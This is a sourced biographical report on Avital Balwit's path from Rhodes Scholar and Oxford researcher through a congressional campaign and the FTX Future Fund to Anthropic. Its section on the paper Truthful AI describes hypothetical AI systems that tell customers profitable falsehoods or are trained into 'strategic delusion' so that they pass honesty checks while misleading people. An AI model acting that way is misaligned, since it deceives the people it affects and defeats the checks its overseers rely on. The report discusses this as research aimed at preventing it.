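# Avital Balwit's Career: The Future of Humanity Institute, the FTX Future Fund and Anthropic

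## Her education, from university and scholarship announcements

Avital Balwit is chief of staff to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. A chief of staff is a senior aide who works directly for an executive and coordinates that executive's priorities. Balwit comes from Portland, Oregon, and she reached the job through research, politics and philanthropy rather than through engineering. In outline:

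- November 2020: as a fourth-year student at the University of Virginia, she wins a Rhodes Scholarship, an award that pays for graduate study at Oxford University.
- Early 2020s: she does research at the Future of Humanity Institute, a group at Oxford that studied large-scale risks to humanity.
- Spring 2022: she manages the campaign of Carrick Flynn, a Democrat running for Congress in Oregon.
- 2022: she works at the FTX Future Fund, where Balwit's profile on the Effective Altruism Forum places her. The fund ran mainly on money from the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and made grants from February to November of that year.
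- By May 2025: she is chief of staff at Anthropic, the title under which The Free Press' *How to Prepare for the AI Takeover* introduced her to its subscribers.

The first of the five entries is the best documented, because universities and scholarship trusts publicise their winners. But their announcements are mostly praise and the winners' plans, and Balwit's plans drew on ideas that need some explaining first.

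### The ideas and the institute

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanent and drastic damage to humanity's future. A catastrophe that left many survivors would still count if civilisation never recovered from it.

Longtermism is the view that one of the most important moral tasks today is to make the distant future go better. Proponents usually argue that if humanity avoids extinction, future people may vastly outnumber everyone alive today, and if their lives matter as much as ours, even slightly reducing the chance of extinction could do enormous good. Critics doubt that anyone can foresee the effects of their actions so far ahead, and some deny that we owe anything to people who may never exist.

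Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how money and careers can do the most good. Its members disagree about the answer. Some give to global health charities, while others, persuaded by longtermism, work on pandemics or AI. Members tend to plan their careers around doing the most good.

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was the academic home of much of this thinking. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it at Oxford in 2005, initially for three years, and it closed in 2024. Anders Sandberg, a researcher there, wrote its history in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), and warned that his account would be neither unbiased nor complete. He describes a group of philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists whom the institute tried to shield from ordinary academic pressures. In its first years it had three salaried researchers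 besides the director, and much of their work concerned the ethics of human enhancement, such as improving people's thinking.

AI became a major focus only later. Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, the 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*. FHI hired technical researchers on AI safety in 2011 and 2012. Sandberg also lists among FHI's projects an Oxford programme on future technology that began in 2011. There, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne produced their much-cited estimate that automation may put 47% of jobs at risk, a figure that Sandberg says people have often misunderstood. So a student who set out to join FHI in 2020 was choosing an institute that had worked on both human extinction and the future of work.

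### The award

On 21 November 2020, Elliot Gerson, the American secretary of the Rhodes Trust, announced the 32 American Rhodes Scholars. The whole selection was held online for the first time because of the pandemic. According to the Rhodes Trust (2020), more than 2,300 students began an application, and 288 colleges and universities endorsed 953 of them. Of those, 238 reached the final stage, where sixteen district committees chose two winners each.

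Two days later the Jefferson Scholars Foundation's *Fourth Year Jefferson Scholar selected to receive a Rhodes Scholarship* (2020) described Balwit as chosen from a pool of 953 applicants. That figure is correct, but it includes only applicants whom their own colleges had already selected. About one in thirty of them won, compared with fewer than one in seventy of everyone who began an application. Balwit also did not compete directly against all 953. Applicants could enter through their home state or the state where they studied, and the Rhodes Trust's *American Rhodes Scholars-elect for 2021* (2020) lists her under Oregon, in a district whose other winner came from Alaska.

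The scholarship covers university and college fees, living costs and travel to and from England. The Trust put its average value at about $70,000 a year and said it lasts two or three years, occasionally four. Both the foundation and Balwit's university described hers as a two-year scholarship.

The fullest account of Balwit as a student is *Avital Balwit, UVA's 55th Rhodes Scholar, Seeks to Prevent 'Existential Risk'* (University of Virginia, 2020), published on 23 November. She was taking a double major in political and social thought and in cognitive science, and held a Jefferson Scholarship, a merit award for undergraduates at Virginia. (The Rhodes Trust called the first major "Politics and Social Thought", but it warned that its hastily prepared biographies might contain small errors, and the university is the better authority on its own courses.) According to the Trust's biography,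 her senior thesis was about the problems that large technology companies pose for regulators in taxation, antitrust, privacy and attention. She had also published short stories and poems.

Mark Schwartz, a politics professor, told the university that Balwit had talked her way into a fourth-year seminar as a first-year student by showing that she already understood most of its main themes. Andrus Ashoo, who directed the office that supports scholarship applicants, said she had spent several months taking calls from constituents for one of Oregon's US senators.

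### What she planned to do

Balwit told the university that she hoped to complete a BPhil in philosophy, a graduate degree, at Oxford. She planned to focus on existential risks and work with FHI and the Global Priorities Institute, another Oxford group, which studied how to rank the world's problems and the means of solving them. She named Toby Ord, Nick Bostrom, William MacAskill and Hilary Greaves as the philosophers who drew her there. All four are central to the literature on existential risk or longtermism.

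After Oxford she intended to go to law school, then work in the US government as a legislative aide, and eventually become a diplomat or an elected official. She wanted to help her government "consider and protect the value of future generations, noncitizens and other species". Concern for future generations is the core of longtermism, though she did not use the word in the remarks the university printed. She thought the answer was political, "a more collaborative world order" that would explicitly value humanity's long-term survival.

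She defined existential risk more narrowly than usual, as catastrophes that could cause human extinction, leaving out lasting damage that survivors might suffer. The Rhodes Trust's biography of her instead mentioned "existential risks like climate change" and her interest in international collaboration to prevent catastrophe. It is unclear from the biography whether the climate change example was hers or came from whoever condensed her application.

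The university's article mentions AI, the subject of her later career, only when citing Anton Korinek, a Virginia economist who studies the economics of AI and later wrote a paper with her. The article paraphrases him as saying that she was very interested in what advanced AI would mean for humanity, and that it might bring vast increases in prosperity and knowledge or be catastrophic, "causing mass unemployment and destroying the livelihood of the majority of humans".

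That is a different worry from extinction, because a society could in principle support people who lose their livelihoods. Mass unemployment becomes an existential risk in the full sense only if the damage is drastic and permanent. Korinek was therefore describing two interests in 2020, human survival and the economic effects of AI. His account is second-hand, and he was describing a student whose interests overlapped with his own research. None of the remarks the university quoted from Balwit herself mention AI. Still, his remark is decent evidence that her interest in AI and work came before any job at an AI company, since the university published it years before she held the Anthropic post.

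### How much the announcements can bear

The award notices are good evidence of what Balwit studied and that the Rhodes Trust chose her, since the university and the Trust knew these facts directly and the three organisations agree on the essentials. They are much weaker evidence of her abilities. Everyone the university quoted about her worked there, and Ashoo had come to know her through the application itself. The Jefferson Scholars Foundation wrote that she had won for scholarly achievement, character, commitment to the common good and leadership potential, which closely matches the criteria the Rhodes Trust applies to every candidate. Schwartz's story about the seminar is better evidence than any of the adjectives because it describes something Balwit did.

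The announcements record only what she intended to do, and the dates show that she did not follow her plans in the order she gave. Two years at Oxford from October 2021 would have ended in the summer of 2023. Law school in the United States normally takes three more years, so she would have finished in 2026, before starting government work. But she was at Anthropic by May 2025. The political part of her plan came early, as she was running a congressional campaign within about eighteen months of winning the scholarship.

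### Whether she studied for an Oxford degree

In November 2020, the Rhodes Trust named Balwit one of 32 "Scholars-elect", whose selection its trustees still had to ratify after an Oxford college accepted them. The award did not yet make her an Oxford student, though many short biographies treat "Rhodes Scholar" as if it meant "Oxford graduate". Her entry says that she "proposes" to pursue the BPhil. The verb doesn't signal doubt, since the Trust also used it for another winner and varied between "plans", "intends" and "will" for the rest.

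The Rhodes Trust's *American Rhodes Scholarship Winners 2021* (2021) is dated 1 July 2021, but the Trust almost certainly wrote it in 2020, just after the selection, and added the date later. The notice gives October 2021 as the Oxford start date for all 32 winners, but it also describes them as about to complete their applications for courses "next year", a phrase that fits only 2020. It therefore doesn't show whether Balwit was still due to start at Oxford as of summer 2021.

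The best evidence against an uninterrupted degree is Balwit's work as campaign manager for Carrick Flynn in Oregon. Flynn's statement of candidacy, filed with the federal election regulator, the FEC (2022), is dated 19 January 2022, and he lost the Democratic primary on 17 May, according to Ballotpedia's *Carrick Flynn*. In March, Willamette Week's *Independent Expenditures for Congressional Candidate Carrick Flynn Approach $6 Million* (2022) quoted Balwit, as his campaign manager, presenting him as an expert on preparing for pandemics. On Monday 11 April, OPB (2022), Oregon's public broadcaster, asked her about outside groups' advertising for Flynn. OPB referred to her as "he", but the unusual name, the Portland connection and the matching job title in Willamette Week leave little doubt that this is the same person.

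If she had started at Oxford in October 2021, these months would have fallen in the middle of her first year. Managing a contested primary some 5,000 miles away would be hard to combine with full-time graduate study, but it does not prove that she never enrolled. Neither the newspaper nor the broadcaster said when she took the job or where she was living, and Oxford was on its Easter vacation on 11 April. She could have begun the course and then suspended it or left, or she could have deferred her place or given it up before term began. She could also have studied while managing the campaign, though that seems the least likely.

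Her own account is available here only second-hand, through tmfnk's *VIP VIP Avital Balwit* (2025), an outsider's summary of her personal website. It mentions the Rhodes Scholarship, research at Oxford, the House campaign and grantmaking, but no Oxford degree. People usually list their degrees, so the omission is weak evidence that she doesn't have one, though whoever wrote the summary may have left it out. "Research at Oxford" doesn't imply a degree either, because someone could work as a researcher at FHI without being a student of the university.

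The Rhodes Trust's *Eden Yitbarek* gives a 2021 scholar's Oxford college, Green Templeton, and her status as an alumna of the scholarship. A similar page naming Balwit's college would probably settle whether she took up her place. Searches turned up no such page, but that is weak evidence at best that she didn't, since the Trust may not publish one for every scholar. They also turned up no statement by Balwit, the Trust or the university that she enrolled, deferred, withdrew or graduated. Oxford's degree records would show whether she finished the BPhil.

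## Her research at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, from her published work

Balwit was doing research at FHI by October 2021, whether or not she ever enrolled as an Oxford student. *Truthful AI* (2021), a paper on AI and lying by Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, lists the institute as her affiliation. Émile P. Torres still described her as a researcher there in January 2022, in *A Harmful Idea*, a hostile reply to one of her essays. These two sources document about three months at FHI. She had probably started earlier, since a paper of more than eighty pages with eight authors takes a while to write. By March 2022 she was managing Carrick Flynn's campaign, but her first and last days at FHI are unknown.

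Her exact post is uncertain too, and "researcher" is about as precise as the evidence allows. Sandberg describes a programme, begun in 2018, that let promising young researchers spend two years at the institute, and he also mentions interns, summer fellows and visitors. Balwit may have been on the two-year programme, since Owen Cotton-Barratt, a joint lead author on *Truthful AI*, ran it, but this is only a guess. An ordinary staff job looks less likely because Oxford's philosophy faculty froze the institute's hiring from 2020, though Sandberg doesn't say whether the freeze had exceptions.

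### Truthful AI

Balwit is the fifth of the paper's eight authors. Its footnotes give Owain Evans and Cotton-Barratt equal credit as first and second authors, and the next two equal credit after them. Fifth place suggests a supporting role but doesn't show which parts she worked on, so this report attributes the ideas below to the group as a whole.

In 2021 Evans and colleagues could still write that AI-produced text was relatively rare. Their main example of a language model was GPT-3, which OpenAI had released the year before, and they were trying to settle the rules before such systems became common. They worried about what determines which of many coherent statements a language model makes. If a company trains a system to sell products, the system will tend to make whatever statements lead to sales, true or not. One system could tell personalised falsehoods to millions of people without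 anyone intending to deceive them. Existing law is poorly suited to this because penalties for lying often depend on intent. Companies are also deterred from lying partly because their employees may be personally liable, which an AI system can't be in the same way.

"Truthful AI" proposes requiring AI systems to be truthful, which means saying only what is true. Honesty is the more obvious requirement, but an honest system says only what it believes, and its beliefs may be false. The paper illustrates the difference with an object in the sky that might be a bird or a plane.

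A system that mistakes a plane for a bird and says "It's a bird" is honest but not truthful. If it says "It's a plane" while still believing it sees a bird, perhaps because someone has trained it to give that answer, its statement is true but dishonest. A system that recognises the plane and still calls it a bird is neither truthful nor honest. An evaluator can check truthfulness by looking at the sky, but checking honesty requires deciding what it means for software to believe something and then looking inside the system.

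A pure honesty standard also has a loophole, which the paper calls "strategic delusion". For example, an operator of birdwatching tours might reward the system for every bird it reports, while an inspector penalises any statement that differs from the system's beliefs. Training could satisfy both of them by producing a system that sincerely takes planes for birds. It would pass every honesty check and still mislead the customers. A truthfulness check would catch the error because it compares statements with the facts rather than with the system's beliefs.

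Under this solution, the inspector no longer has to read the system's beliefs but does have to know the facts, and no system can be right about everything. The authors therefore proposed a weaker rule, that AI should avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that AI systems of the day should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. For example, calling an airliner a bird might be excusable if it were a distant speck, but not at close range. The standard would rise as systems improved, so a mistake that was once excusable could become negligent. The authors rejected a rule against *harmful* falsehoods because tracing the harm from a single statement is slow and expensive, and victims may never learn that they were misled.

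"Truthful AI" proposes two kinds of institution to apply the rule. Adjudication bodies would judge statements that someone had challenged. Certification bodies would assess whether a system as a whole was reliably truthful, both before and after its release. Industry could set up these bodies itself, or governments could create them by law.

Evans and colleagues recognised that the adjudicator is the weak point. Nobody has full knowledge of what is true, and a government or party that captured the adjudicating body could use it for censorship or propaganda. Even without capture, official answers might become entrenched and go uncorrected. As safeguards, they proposed letting AI systems suggest unconventional theories, keeping adjudicators from relying too heavily on precedent, and not applying the rules to human speech. They also aimed only at egregious untruths. That helps in clear-cut cases,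 such as planes and birds, but a contested claim about a vaccine or an election would test the adjudicators much harder.

The institutions would also need AI systems that could pass their tests. GPT-3 repeated popular misconceptions, such as that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, because it had learned to imitate human text. Training a model to win clicks could be worse, since it might learn to produce whatever falsehoods attract them. The paper suggested training on curated text and on human judgements of accuracy. When a system knows more than the people judging it, other AIs could help them, or researchers could build something like a lie detector for models.

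### "Aligned with Whom?"

The sales system also shows a gap in the usual idea of AI alignment, which Evans and colleagues described as building AI that is motivated to help a human principal achieve their goals. If the principal is a company that wants sales, a system that lies to customers may be very well aligned.

Balwit and Anton Korinek, the Virginia economist who had praised her in 2020, addressed this gap in a 2022 paper, "Aligned with Whom? Direct and Social Goals for AI Systems". They distinguished direct alignment, in which a system serves whoever operates it, from social alignment, in which it also serves the other people its actions affect. For example, an AI sales assistant that talks a customer into buying a useless warranty is directly aligned with the seller but not socially aligned.

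The two failures need different remedies. Better engineering can fix a system that misunderstands its operator, but it can't do much about one that correctly carries out the operator's wishes and harms other people. The second failure calls for rules that bind the operator or the system, such as a truthfulness standard. The distinction also fits Korinek's earlier worry about mass unemployment, since an employer that replaces staff with AI may get exactly what it wanted while harming the workers.

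### The exchange with Torres

The best evidence of Balwit's own views at the time is an essay she wrote alone, *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* (Balwit, 2021), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in December. It answered two essays by Torres, an intellectual historian who then wrote as Phil Torres and later appeared as Émile P. Torres in a Current Affairs interview, *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies* (2023). One was *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021), also in Current Affairs. Balwit concentrated on the other, a more comprehensive essay in the magazine Aeon.

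Much of Torres's case rests on arithmetic. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, two of the philosophers who had drawn Balwit to Oxford, had considered a future containing 100 trillion more lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or one in 100 million, would then be worth a million lives. Torres imagined a choice between two buttons, one that saves a million living people and one that makes this cut, and objected that a longtermist would have to toss a coin. With a larger estimate of the future population, a longtermist would have to choose the second button. Torres feared that leaders who reasoned this way could excuse almost any atrocity.

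Torres's reply to Balwit, posted on the forum LessWrong on 14 January 2022, began with Balwit's job. Nick Bostrom, one of the main targets of Torres's criticism, ran FHI, so Balwit was defending "her boss' views". Torres thought that agreeing with the criticism would have ended Balwit's chances of future jobs or funding.

Balwit worked for Bostrom, which was a conflict of interest, and the text of her essay doesn't mention it. But Torres offered no evidence that it had changed what she wrote. Balwit told a commenter that several people outside the movement had asked her about Torres's essays and that she had nothing good to send them. She posted a link to Torres's reply under her own essay, without endorsing it, because Torres was not on the forum at the time. The field was not united against Torres, either. Months earlier, Belfield (2021), in *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*,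 had written on the same forum that many of Torres's criticisms of Bostrom "strike true", though not against newer versions of longtermism, and readers voted the post up. Balwit's main charge was that Torres quoted selectively, which anyone can check regardless of who employed her.

#### The quotations

Two of her examples hold up well. Torres had quoted Bostrom as saying that priorities "one, two, three, and four" should be to reduce existential risk. Balwit pointed out that the sentence begins "For standard utilitarians", so Bostrom was stating what follows from one moral theory. A later paper, *Beyond Existential Risk*, cites the same line and keeps the qualifier. Torres answered that the target was the view Bostrom set out, whatever he believed, and that Peter Singer, a prominent utilitarian, had discussed it in the same way. That is a fair way to criticise an argument, but it doesn't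 excuse cutting the words that show whose argument it is. Still, Bostrom thought that many people who aren't utilitarians should care about losing such a large future, so the qualifier limits his claim less than Balwit implied.

Her second example was from *The Future of Humanity* (2009), where Bostrom called a recoverable collapse of civilisation "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". Torres left out the next sentence, in which Bostrom suggests that perhaps we should regard both such a collapse and an existential catastrophe as unimaginably bad. Torres replied that this concession makes no difference to Bostrom's wider thinking, where existential risk always comes first. That may be true, but readers needed to see the concession to judge.

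Balwit's third example is weaker, though she called it "particularly egregious". Nick Beckstead, later her colleague at the FTX Future Fund, had written in his doctoral thesis that saving a life in a rich country might be substantially more important than saving one in a poor country. He argued that richer countries innovate more and their workers produce more, which could benefit later generations. Balwit stressed that he meant this only if all else were equal, and that it isn't, because donations go further in poor countries. She added that he had given thousands of dollars to fight global poverty while living on about $20,000 a year. But Current Affairs had quoted the passage at length, including the words "other things being equal".

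The dispute over Beckstead was about what the passage implies. Torres wrote in the magazine that critics "might suggest" it supports white supremacy, and in the reply Torres personally drew that conclusion. Beckstead was comparing the side effects of saving different lives and did not claim that some people are worth more than others, so the label is misleading for most readers. Torres had a better argument, which was that something may be wrong with a theory if it implies we should help the poor only because helping them happens to be cheap. Beckstead's generosity doesn't answer that argument.

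#### Climate change

Balwit accused Torres of confusing the claim that climate change isn't an existential risk with the claim that longtermists don't care about it. She said longtermists think climate change is worth fighting but disagree about whether it could cause extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. She thought the answer to that question determined whether climate change counts as an existential risk.

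Torres denied ever saying that longtermists don't care at all, and the claim does not appear in the magazine essay. Torres did argue there that, on the longtermist view, "we shouldn't be too concerned" even if billions died, as long as civilisation survived well enough to recover. Balwit therefore slightly overstated the charge. Torres also tentatively agreed that climate change is unlikely to be an existential risk as longtermists define the term, but objected to the definition, so the remaining disagreement between the two was mostly about priorities.

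Balwit's best point here was about where extra money should go. By her figures, philanthropists were giving $5–9 billion a year to climate work, and governments and companies were spending hundreds of billions more, while longtermist causes received roughly $200 million. Someone with a little extra money could sensibly give it to the neglected longtermist causes and still want society to spend much more on the climate. Torres didn't address this argument in reply.

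But it doesn't fully rescue the theory. Greaves and MacAskill had written that we can often begin evaluating actions by ignoring their effects in the first 100 or even 1,000 years, and that short-run effects serve as "little more than tie-breakers". Much of the suffering from climate change will come in that period. Balwit was right that longtermists care about this suffering, but on the strongest version of their argument, it would rarely decide what they should do.

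The dispute continued after the exchange. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Climate Change* (2022) includes a rebuttal of Torres's later claim that longtermist writing leaves readers with a "rosy picture of the climate crisis". It quotes a warning from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, one of Torres's examples, that climate change could destabilise society and put millions into poverty.

#### What "potential" means

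Longtermists define existential risks as threats to humanity's "potential", which Torres described as a future of digital "posthumans" spread across space. Balwit replied that it means, first of all, the billions of people who would otherwise get to live. If everyone on earth became sterile, many would grieve, but she thought there would be a further loss because eventually nobody would be around to hear music or laugh at a joke.

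Torres flatly disagreed, giving the example of Jack, who could have been born twenty years ago but wasn't. Nobody mourns Jack, and he isn't missing anything, because he never existed. On this view, we owe a great deal to whoever will exist, but we have no duty to make sure more people exist.

Philosophers have argued over this for decades, and neither writer settled it. But Torres did find a real problem with Balwit's examples. Balwit asked whether we should ignore an asteroid due in 200 years, or store nuclear waste safely for only a few generations. Almost everyone would say no, but in both cases the victims would be people who exist when the harm arrives. The examples support protecting future people, which Torres also favoured, but they don't show what Balwit needed to show, that it is bad if future people never exist. One sympathetic commenter advised her to present that claim as her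 own view and not as a fact.

She was more persuasive on the digital posthumans. She wrote that some longtermists want such a future and others would prefer a peaceful, healthy humanity that never leaves Earth, but that both groups want to keep the choice open. For the same reason, she counted an inescapable totalitarian state as an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. Torres objected that the definition would also cover a world of contented green villages that gave up advanced technology for good. That depends on whether the villagers' descendants could change their minds.

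#### Her ethics, and the question of harm

Balwit wrote that Torres took all longtermists to be utilitarians, "which is simply false. I am not." Utilitarians hold that we should bring about the greatest total wellbeing. She argued that many moral views could support longtermism, and pointed to religious longtermists and to others who believe in duties that don't depend on consequences. She didn't say which moral view she held.

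Her statement is good evidence of her own views but weaker evidence against Torres, because a person can reject utilitarianism and still rely on arguments that are strongest if it is true. One commenter pointed out that Torres had called longtermism's moral view "closely associated" with total utilitarianism, which is a weaker claim than that every longtermist is a utilitarian. Another replied that the qualifier made little difference. The philosopher Alice Crary later made a more careful version of the criticism in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023). She wrote that longtermists often insist on respecting moral uncertainty but still incline towards consequentialism, the family of theories that judge actions by their results.

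Balwit relied partly on the character of the longtermists she knew when addressing whether longtermism could justify atrocities. They gave to charity, worked to prevent nuclear war and were often vegetarian, so they seemed unlikely to cause harm lightly. She recognized that this was weak evidence about future longtermists, and added that the movement's own writers had warned against following expected-value calculations to extreme conclusions. Torres had cited one such warning, from the Swedish scholar Olle Häggström. Balwit objected that Häggström supports longtermism and resented how people used the quotation. Her objection clarifies Häggström's position but doesn't undo his warning.

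Torres's reply covered about half of Balwit's essay, stopping before the sections on harm, utilitarianism and technology, and promised to return to the rest. The technology section is the closest to Balwit's later career. Torres had called longtermism self-defeating because its supporters want the advanced technology that they think could destroy us. Balwit answered that many of them would slow technology down if they could, but that a general pause seemed "deeply implausible" short of a disaster. She argued that if they campaigned for one, they would probably lose the chance to make development safer from within, and that longtermist researchers already worked with the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI.

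## Her work at the FTX Future Fund, from the fund's own posts

In her December 2021 essay, Balwit defended Nick Beckstead's doctoral thesis and estimated that longtermist causes received roughly $200 million a year. By the following summer she was working for Beckstead at the FTX Future Fund, which planned to give away at least $100 million in 2022 and thought it could give up to $1 billion, five times her estimate for the whole field.

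### The fund and its donors

The Future Fund was part of the FTX Foundation, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It opened on 28 February 2022 with *Announcing the Future Fund*, by Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022), and offered grants and investments to projects that might improve humanity's long-term prospects. Most of the foundation's money came from FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh also made major contributions. Bankman-Fried had decided at twenty to "earn to give", or make as much money as possible to donate it.

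Four people ran the fund at its launch: Beckstead as chief executive, Leopold Aschenbrenner, William MacAskill and Ketan Ramakrishnan. Balwit became the fifth. Beckstead told a commenter that their outlook was very similar to that of Open Philanthropy, an older and larger funder. They wanted to test methods of giving, and used three in the first months.

- **Open call:** the team published a list of project ideas and let anyone apply for money until 21 March.
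- **Regranting:** the team gave outside people budgets from which they chose grants themselves.
- **Staff-led grants:** the team funded projects that it had come across on its own.

Regranting was the least conventional of these. The fund gave outsiders, called regrantors, budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars to make grants. Staff screened each grant for possible harms and conflicts of interest, but their default was to approve it, usually within 72 hours. The idea was that regrantors would know of promising people whom the staff would never hear about. For example, one regrantor read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a law student with a pending offer from a law firm. The fund approved a grant within 24 hours, and Leach went into biosecurity instead.

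### When she joined

The launch post names only the first four people as the team. Balwit first appears in *Future Fund June 2022 Update*, by Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in the first hour of 1 July. It announced that she "has recently joined", and its byline includes her forum username, "ab". Going by the fund's posts, she joined between 28 February and the end of June.

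She had been managing Carrick Flynn's campaign, and he lost his primary on 17 May, so she most likely started at the fund between then and the end of June, though the two jobs could have overlapped. Longterm Wiki's *FTX Future Fund*, an online reference page, says she joined full time in June. That fits, but the page is not a strong source, because it puts the fund's early spending on AI safety at about $32 million, while the fund itself reported $20 million for AI of every kind.

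She stayed until the whole team resigned on 10 November, so she probably worked there for between four and six months.

### The June update

By the time of the update, the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, and it expected to make another $25 million worth soon. The table gives the amounts in millions of dollars, and some rows and columns don't quite add up because of rounding.

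| Area | Number of grants | Total | Regranting | Open call | Staff-led |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective altruism | 61 | 34 | 7 | 3 | 24 |
| Biorisk and recovery from catastrophe | 30 | 30 | 1 | 12 | 18 |
| Artificial intelligence | 76 | 20 | 11 | 5 | 5 |
| Other | 17 | 16 | under 1 | 1 | 15 |
| Empowering exceptional people | 18 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Epistemic institutions (such as forecasting) | 21 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
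| Economic growth | 9 | 7 | 5 | under 1 | 2 |
| Values and reflective processes | 13 | 3 | 1 | under 1 | 2 |
| Great power relations | 6 | 2 | under 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Research to help the fund improve | 4 | 1 | under 1 | under 1 | 1 |
| Space governance | 7 | under 1 | under 1 | under 1 | 0 |
| **All areas** | **262** | **132** | **31** (168 grants) | **27** (69 grants) | **73** (25 grants) |

Balwit put her name to the fund's report, but her colleagues had largely done the work it describes before she arrived. The open call closed in March, and the team decided on a large majority of the applications within about two weeks, while she was still speaking for Flynn's campaign. Regranting reached its full size in early April.

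The fund had set out to test decentralised giving, but more than half of its money went to the 25 grants that staff found themselves. The largest of these included $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, another longtermist grantmaker, and about $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and supports student groups. AI received the most grants but ranked third in total funding, because many of its grants were small.

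The team liked regranting best. More than 100 people had budgets, though over half of them had not yet made a grant. Staff thought they would have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants, by value, even without deferring to the regrantor. They also thought they would otherwise have missed most of the regrants. If both judgements were right, the regrantors were more useful for finding projects than for evaluating them. But the team was assessing its own programme after a few months, when few of the projects had results.

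The fund did not publish the regrantors' names, and readers on the forum argued about this. Some thought a public list would encourage flattery and let applicants target the most generous regrantor. One of them acknowledged that secrecy had its own risks, including nepotism and too little accountability, and said the open call had previously offset these risks. By then, however, the fund had no plans for another open call in the next few months.

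The open call had disappointed the team. It drew more than 1,700 applications, of which the fund supported 4%, and reviewing them took about twice as long as the team had hoped. Beckstead and colleagues had wanted to attract company founders from outside effective altruism, but most of the good applications came from people already in the movement or already working on the fund's causes. One commenter doubted that this showed much, since three weeks is very little time for an outsider with a full-time job to devise a project. The objection is a good one, because the team couldn't tell whether outsiders were uninterested or had too little time to apply.

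The EA Forum's page about the fund puts its lifetime grants at around $100 million, less than the $132 million the fund had reported by June. The fund's number is the better figure for what it had committed, because the page relies on an archived copy of the fund's public grant lists, which may have been incomplete. Neither number shows how much the fund had paid out.

### The AI Worldview Prize

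The fund announced its AI Worldview Prize on 23 September 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* (2022). Balwit's forum profile lists the announcement among her posts. The team called AI the development most likely to change humanity's course this century, but worried that few people had properly checked the judgements behind that belief. It thought it possible that "all of this AI stuff is a misguided sideshow", or that AI deserved even more of its money. It therefore published three probabilities and offered $500,000 for an analysis that changed any of them by enough.

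| Claim | Published probability | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, humanity loses control of it and goes extinct or drastically curtails its potential | 15% | 7% | 35% |
| AGI arrives by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| AGI arrives by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% | none |

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The prize used an economic test, under which AGI would count as having arrived once AI had transformed the world about as profoundly as if software could do any person's job for $25 an hour or less.

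The fund gave the claim about 2043 a probability of 20%, which it treated as fair betting odds of 1 to 4. An essay arguing that computer hardware would improve too slowly would win $500,000 if it lowered the judges' probability to 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, which means cutting the odds by a factor of 2.25. An essay arguing that AGI was close had to raise the probability to 45%, which multiplies the odds by about 3.3, so it needed somewhat stronger evidence. Moving the judges below 3% or above 75% would earn $1.5 million. An essay that moved them only to 12% would miss the $500,000 but could still win one of the smaller awards for useful work.

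The 15% applies only if AGI arrives by 2070, so it is not the overall chance of catastrophe. The fund gave no probability for AGI by 2070, but its other two figures mean that probability must lie between 20% and 60%. The chance of AGI by 2070 followed by this kind of catastrophe is therefore between 3% and 9%.

According to a footnote to the announcement, these numbers are Beckstead's own and not necessarily those of the team or its donors, so none of them can be attributed to Balwit.

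The fund was also judging arguments against its own beliefs, after spending tens of millions of dollars based on those beliefs. As a check, it promised to let a panel of superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, review some of the entries and recommend prizes that the fund had failed to award. This helped guard against the fund being too stubborn to change its mind, but because the panel could not remove winners, it could not correct the fund if a bad argument persuaded it.

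The contest never reached its deadline of 23 December. After FTX failed, Beckstead added a note that the prizes would very probably not be paid. Open Philanthropy (2023) later ran a smaller successor with $225,000 for six winners, and accepted work first published for the original contest.

### Her own part in the work

A joint byline shows that Balwit was on the team and allowed her name on the post, but not which grants she assessed, what she argued for or whether her colleagues overruled her. In March, before she joined, Beckstead mentioned "internal disagreement" about which of the fund's areas mattered most, and the joint posts don't show who held which view.

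Balwit's forum account posted three entries to the AI contest, one of them called "Develop Anthropomorphic AGI to Save Humanity from Itself". She probably didn't write them, because the organisers could not win and the fund had promised to post entries submitted through a form. If she was posting them for other people, she handled at least some of the contest's administration, and the essays aren't evidence of her opinions.

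The other clue is an undated comment in which she defended $100,000 prizes for blogs, apparently the Effective Ideas Blog Prize, to which the fund gave $900,000. "Good ideas change the world, or could possibly save it", she wrote. She quoted the physicist David Deutsch on cholera victims who died within sight of hearths where they could have boiled their water, because they didn't know boiling would help. The comment is good evidence that she believed in paying for ideas, but she may have written it before she joined the fund.

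### The collapse

In early November 2022, customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX, which could not pay them all and filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. Federal prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from customers to cover losses at his hedge fund, Alameda Research, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Reuters report (ABI, 2023). Bankman-Fried denied wrongdoing, but a jury convicted him of fraud in November 2023. Ellison, who had run Alameda and helped fund the foundation, pleaded guilty to fraud.

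The Future Fund's team resigned on Thursday 10 November, the day before the bankruptcy. ABI dates the announcement to 11 November, but Reynolds (2022), in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, reported that morning that the team had resigned on Thursday. Reynolds is the better source, having written within a day of the resignation. All five people signed the letter, *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, by Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues.

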